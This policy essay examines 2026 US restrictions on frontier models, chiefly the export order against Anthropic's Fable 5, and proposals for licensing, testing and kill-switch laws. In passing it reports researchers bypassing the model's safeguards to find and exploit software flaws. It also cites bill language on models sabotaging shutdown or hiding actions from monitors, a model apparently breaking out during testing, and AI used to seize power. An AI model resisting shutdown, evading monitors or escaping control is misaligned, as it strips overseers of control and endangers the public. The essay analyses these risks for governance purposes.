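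OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The limit also applied to Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

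The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff and some of its computing power. It would also quickly tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

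The Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

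Later models have reached the public. The one described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is available to ordinary subscribers and through three cloud companies. But outsiders can't tell from a launch whether officials tested the model first or asked for changes, and they can't check this against a framework they haven't seen. The government also still helps review applicants for the most permissive Mythos access.

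### How voluntary was it?

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it without being punished. OpenAI didn't test whether it could, but Sacks's account of the Anthropic dispute suggests that it couldn't. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix a weakness or withdraw its model, Anthropic refused, and the export order followed. Two weeks later, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request from the same government as close to an instruction.

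Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the June order a stark contradiction of the executive order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The contradiction is weaker in law, because that statement stops officials from using the section to create a licence but doesn't stop them from using export controls. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have. The executive order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that relied on the promise of no licensing had no legal claim when the Commerce Department required a licence ten days later.

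### Is using a model an export?

The government hasn't published its legal basis for the June order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces under a 2018 law. These let BIS send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence, without public notice or comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

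The regulations also contain a deemed-export rule. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the rule treats this as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an export order could apply to a foreign engineer working in Anthropic's own office.

It is much less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Model weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

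The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include software for cyberattacks. This argument would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted.

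The broadest reading, that any foreign use of the model is an export, is the most doubtful. BIS's old opinions on rented computing power support the opposite view, and export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. If the House thought the Remote Access Security Act was needed, the government could not safely assume that existing law already covered remote use.

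Courts are unlikely to settle this soon. The controls ended after 18 days, far sooner than most lawsuits conclude, and the 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A company could still bring a constitutional claim.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says developers and their customers now need to consider controls based on users' nationality. A provider that can check nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order. That would reduce the disruption, but it might tempt a government to issue such orders more often, since few of its own voters would lose access.

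### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The June dispute began with a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Sacks said that the source was a highly credible partner of both sides, and that the weakness was serious and enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the export order was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

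Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order withheld only what attackers could get elsewhere.

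Anthropic has published far more evidence than the government, but the evidence comes from its own tests, and it had a commercial interest in resuming sales. Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department may therefore have acted before hearing from its own specialists, or despite their view. Another possibility is that officials agreed the safeguards were strong in general but still thought this gap was worth closing.

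The claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to judge. Neither of its June statements mentions a request to act. During the shutdown, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often. Both sides could cite this as support, since the weakness was fixable but Anthropic might earlier have thought the fix would block too much harmless work.

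Critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the government had published no standard, so it couldn't show that it would have treated another company the same way.

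### Company, executive or regulator?

| | Company | Executive branch | Regulator under a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its model best, but has little secret intelligence about attackers | Has the intelligence, but depends on companies for access to models | Has to hire specialists, then learns from many cases |
| Speed | Hours | Hours for an order, longer for a careful review | Weeks or months without emergency powers |
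| Answers to | Owners and customers | Voters, Congress and, to a limited extent, courts | Courts and Congress, under published rules |
| Likely abuse | Favouring investors and excluding rivals | Rewarding allies and punishing critics | Protecting the big companies it deals with most |

The June case shows that expertise inside one organisation isn't enough. Anthropic, US and British government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found something new. But Amazon's involvement also shows that letting a company select its own partners is awkward. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, one of its suppliers and a member of Project Glasswing. It would probably have qualified under any fair test, because so many organisations run their software on its computers, but nobody outside Anthropic could apply one.

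The executive branch acted fastest but took the longest to correct itself. Its order took effect within hours and lasted 18 days, though the fault that prompted it may have been minor. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argued that the government had no established procedure for such a case. A fast decision is valuable when a model is helping someone attack a power grid, but a government that can stop a model within hours also needs a way to correct its mistakes quickly.

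The Center for American Progress imagines how an administration could misuse a secret power to choose partners. The administration could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival that the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. They are still useful tests because, under the June arrangements, the public and the disadvantaged side might not find out about such misuse.

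Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the third option two days before the government acted against the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, he argued that frontier models should go through testing similar to that required for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

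Until recently, Amodei favoured only transparency requirements, partly because early rules tend to aim at the wrong thing. He writes that in Anthropic's own voluntary framework, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, but a regulator may have to wait for Congress. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that the proposal would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The accusation has some force, since compulsory tests would burden a new rival more than they would Anthropic.

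Every possible decider seems to have weaknesses, but different deciders can make different decisions. A company can handle thousands of ordinary applications under criteria that a regulator has approved. The executive can have a brief emergency power, since it sees threats that the others don't. A regulator is suited to decisions that affect a whole industry, such as where to set a threshold, and it could also hear appeals from applicants a company has rejected.

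### China's filing system

China has had formal approval rules for longer than the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this works much like a licence to release. The agency said 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

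The criteria are public and partly numerical. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that undermines state power. In sample tests, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer. The American arrangements don't appear to have a limit like the second one, which guards against excessive caution.

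China publishes the criteria for its tests, so in 2026 a Chinese developer knew more about its government's tests than most American developers knew about theirs. Publishing the criteria makes the system predictable but doesn't make it fair, because the tests also enforce political censorship and a company has little chance of challenging them in an independent court.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public, and they don't cover services for foreigners. A developer could therefore need approval for a chatbot in Shanghai but not for posting the same model's weights on an international download site. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would start to close this gap, for reasons related more to security than to speech.

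### Allies and poorer countries

The June order treated friendly and hostile countries alike. A British hospital lost access on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. When Trump met other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies in France on 17 June, the other G7 countries had been cut off for five days. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

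If an allied country's banks and power companies use an American model for defence, an American official can switch off part of that defence without consulting the country's government. Executive Order 14409 gives no foreign government a role in choosing trusted partners. An ally could ask for a guaranteed place, but it can't easily prepare its case without knowing whether the framework allows companies to share a model with it.

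Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules and spread AI's economic benefits among members. The coalition would deny adversaries access to the supply chain and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Allies could benefit considerably, particularly if the coalition had to consult its members before cutting any of them off.

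Poorer countries would have less say, because the founding members would write the standards. A government that needed AI for its clinics would have to accept those standards or do without. Amodei suggests joint approval of AI-designed drugs as one way to bring the benefits to developing countries. This would help even where few people could use a frontier model directly, but it wouldn't give governments any influence over who gets the model. A fairer coalition would give poorer countries seats before settling its rules. The founders might resist, since every extra member slows agreement.

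### Does restriction concentrate power?

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, makes the best-known argument that restricting access to AI concentrates power. Howard wrote it partly in response to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that a trained model is a general-purpose tool, so its developer can't ensure that people will use it only for safe things. A government that insists on safety must therefore keep the full model away from most people, while the developers and the officials who supervise them still have it. The more capable the model, the greater their advantage over everyone else, and the more their jobs will attract people who want power. Howard feared that strict licensing could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, and preferred to regulate harmful uses.

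*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme case, the use of AI to seize power illegally. People who attempt this have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, many of whom may refuse. AI could do their work without refusing. The dangers the paper identifies include exclusive access to the most capable models and AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a particular leader. Amodei similarly worries that a fully automated drone army might carry out orders that trained soldiers would recognise as unlawful.

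Several developments in 2026 fit this argument. Companies kept their strongest models for themselves, and a few officials decided in private who else could have the next best. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used those models to seize power, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the argument is about what such an arrangement would allow once models are more capable.

Publishing a model's weights would only partly equalise power, contrary to what opponents of restriction sometimes assume. If one organisation has 100,000 chips and another has ten, both can run the same open model, but the first can run 10,000 times as many copies. Publication also gives the model to terrorists and to anyone planning a coup, with no provider to notice what they do with it. A would-be dictator with a downloaded model and a large data centre would face fewer obstacles than one who had to ask a company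 for access.

Giving more people access to a model raises the risk that someone will use it to cause mass deaths, but it can lower the risk that someone will abuse it to gain power unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in a million would try to cause mass deaths. Even if vetting doesn't help, there is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 vetted users include such a person, while 100 million users would include about a hundred. Now suppose that each independent body with full access has an even chance of noticing that someone is abusing a model to gain power. One body would miss the abuse half the time, three would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 0.1% of the time.

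On those assumptions, giving access to a handful of independent institutions provides most of the protection against a seizure of power, and opening the model to everyone adds a lot of risk for little further gain. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing access among several bodies, such as different branches of government. The bodies' independence matters more than their number. Three agencies whose heads can all be fired by the president may offer no more protection than one, and the same may be true of three companies that depend on the same government for contracts.

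This addresses the fear of a coup better than it addresses Howard's wider complaint, because people can be at a disadvantage to a company or a tax office without anyone breaking the law. Amodei suggests that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have the right to AI at least as capable as whatever the government is using in that action. This would equalise power where an imbalance does the most damage, without requiring publication. It would be hard to apply if the government used a restricted model, because few defence lawyers would pass the vetting for one that capable. It would also work only if officials had to reveal which model they used.

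### Limits on the power to restrict

Published criteria are the easiest limit to introduce. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House framework made public, and that only the big companies had read it. A start-up can't build a model to meet requirements that only its largest rivals have seen. The administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from testing, but their developers would still want to know what might end the exemption.

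There are good reasons to keep the NSA's test questions secret. A developer could train its model to do badly on them, and some questions might reveal weaknesses in real systems. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long they have, what kinds of ability they consider and how a developer can respond, without revealing any questions.

Whoever decides who gets access also needs criteria for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a method of getting round safeguards by how much ability the method unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's account is right, the method in the Amazon report would have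 scored low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have been arguing about the same question. But companies that sell AI shouldn't have the final word on the scale, because they benefit from low scores.

A deadline limits delay only if the rule specifies what happens when it passes. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model but doesn't specify what happens after that. If the developer may then release the model automatically, officials have to hurry, and a weak test may let a dangerous model through. If the developer must wait for approval, officials can block a model by doing nothing. Automatic release makes sense for hosted models, which a provider can withdraw later. For published weights, it would be safer to require officials to ask a court for more time.

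The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. It covers models whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those controls, in proportion to the danger. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold.

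*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of 23 July, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill lets the Secretary use that power only after determining that a "covered incident" has happened, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A credible warning wouldn't be enough. This requirement guards against arbitrary orders, but it may also prevent the Secretary from acting until someone has been hurt.

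Under this bill, the Secretary probably couldn't have issued the June order, because the list of incidents mostly covers models that misbehave on their own, and a person who talks a model into finding software flaws is misusing it. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is much closer to what the bill is meant to cover, but it might still fall outside it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and it is debatable whether a test still counts as structured testing after the model has broken out. The bill also applies only to models that a company offers to others, so a model that OpenAI never planned to release might not be covered at all.

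A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five more days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. Anthropic might have had a formal decision in a week instead of waiting 18 days. But the official who issued the order would also decide the appeal, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a company could lose its customers before it won its case.

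Court review works best when it is quick and judges can see the evidence. American judges can already grant emergency relief within days in other disputes, and they can examine classified material in private. They are less able to judge how dangerous a model is, and many would defer to the government on national security. Independent assessment would help most here. A tester who reported to neither the company nor the department could have repeated the Amazon experiment, tried it on other models and told a judge within a few days whether Fable 5 had done anything unusual. Amodei would require such an assessment before the government blocks a model. In an emergency, the assessment could come straight after a temporary order.

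In his essay, Amodei also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't say what form it should take. One simple form would be to require the government to apply the same test to every comparable model. In June, that would have forced the government either to restrict the other models that could find the same flaws or to explain why Fable 5 was different.

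The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to overturn a restriction, but that power would be weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's national emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. The Kill Switch Act only requires a report to Congress. A better check would be for restrictions to lapse after, say, 60 days unless Congress approved them, because a president who wanted to keep one would then have to win the vote.

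All these limits could fail because the Kill Switch Act would add a new power without removing the old ones. An administration that found the Act's conditions inconvenient could still send an "is informed" letter under export control law. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government uses. Congress would have to write those requirements into export control law as well, and would need to include an exception for cases where disclosure would help an attacker. Officials would be tempted to put every case under the exception, so a judge should have to approve its use.
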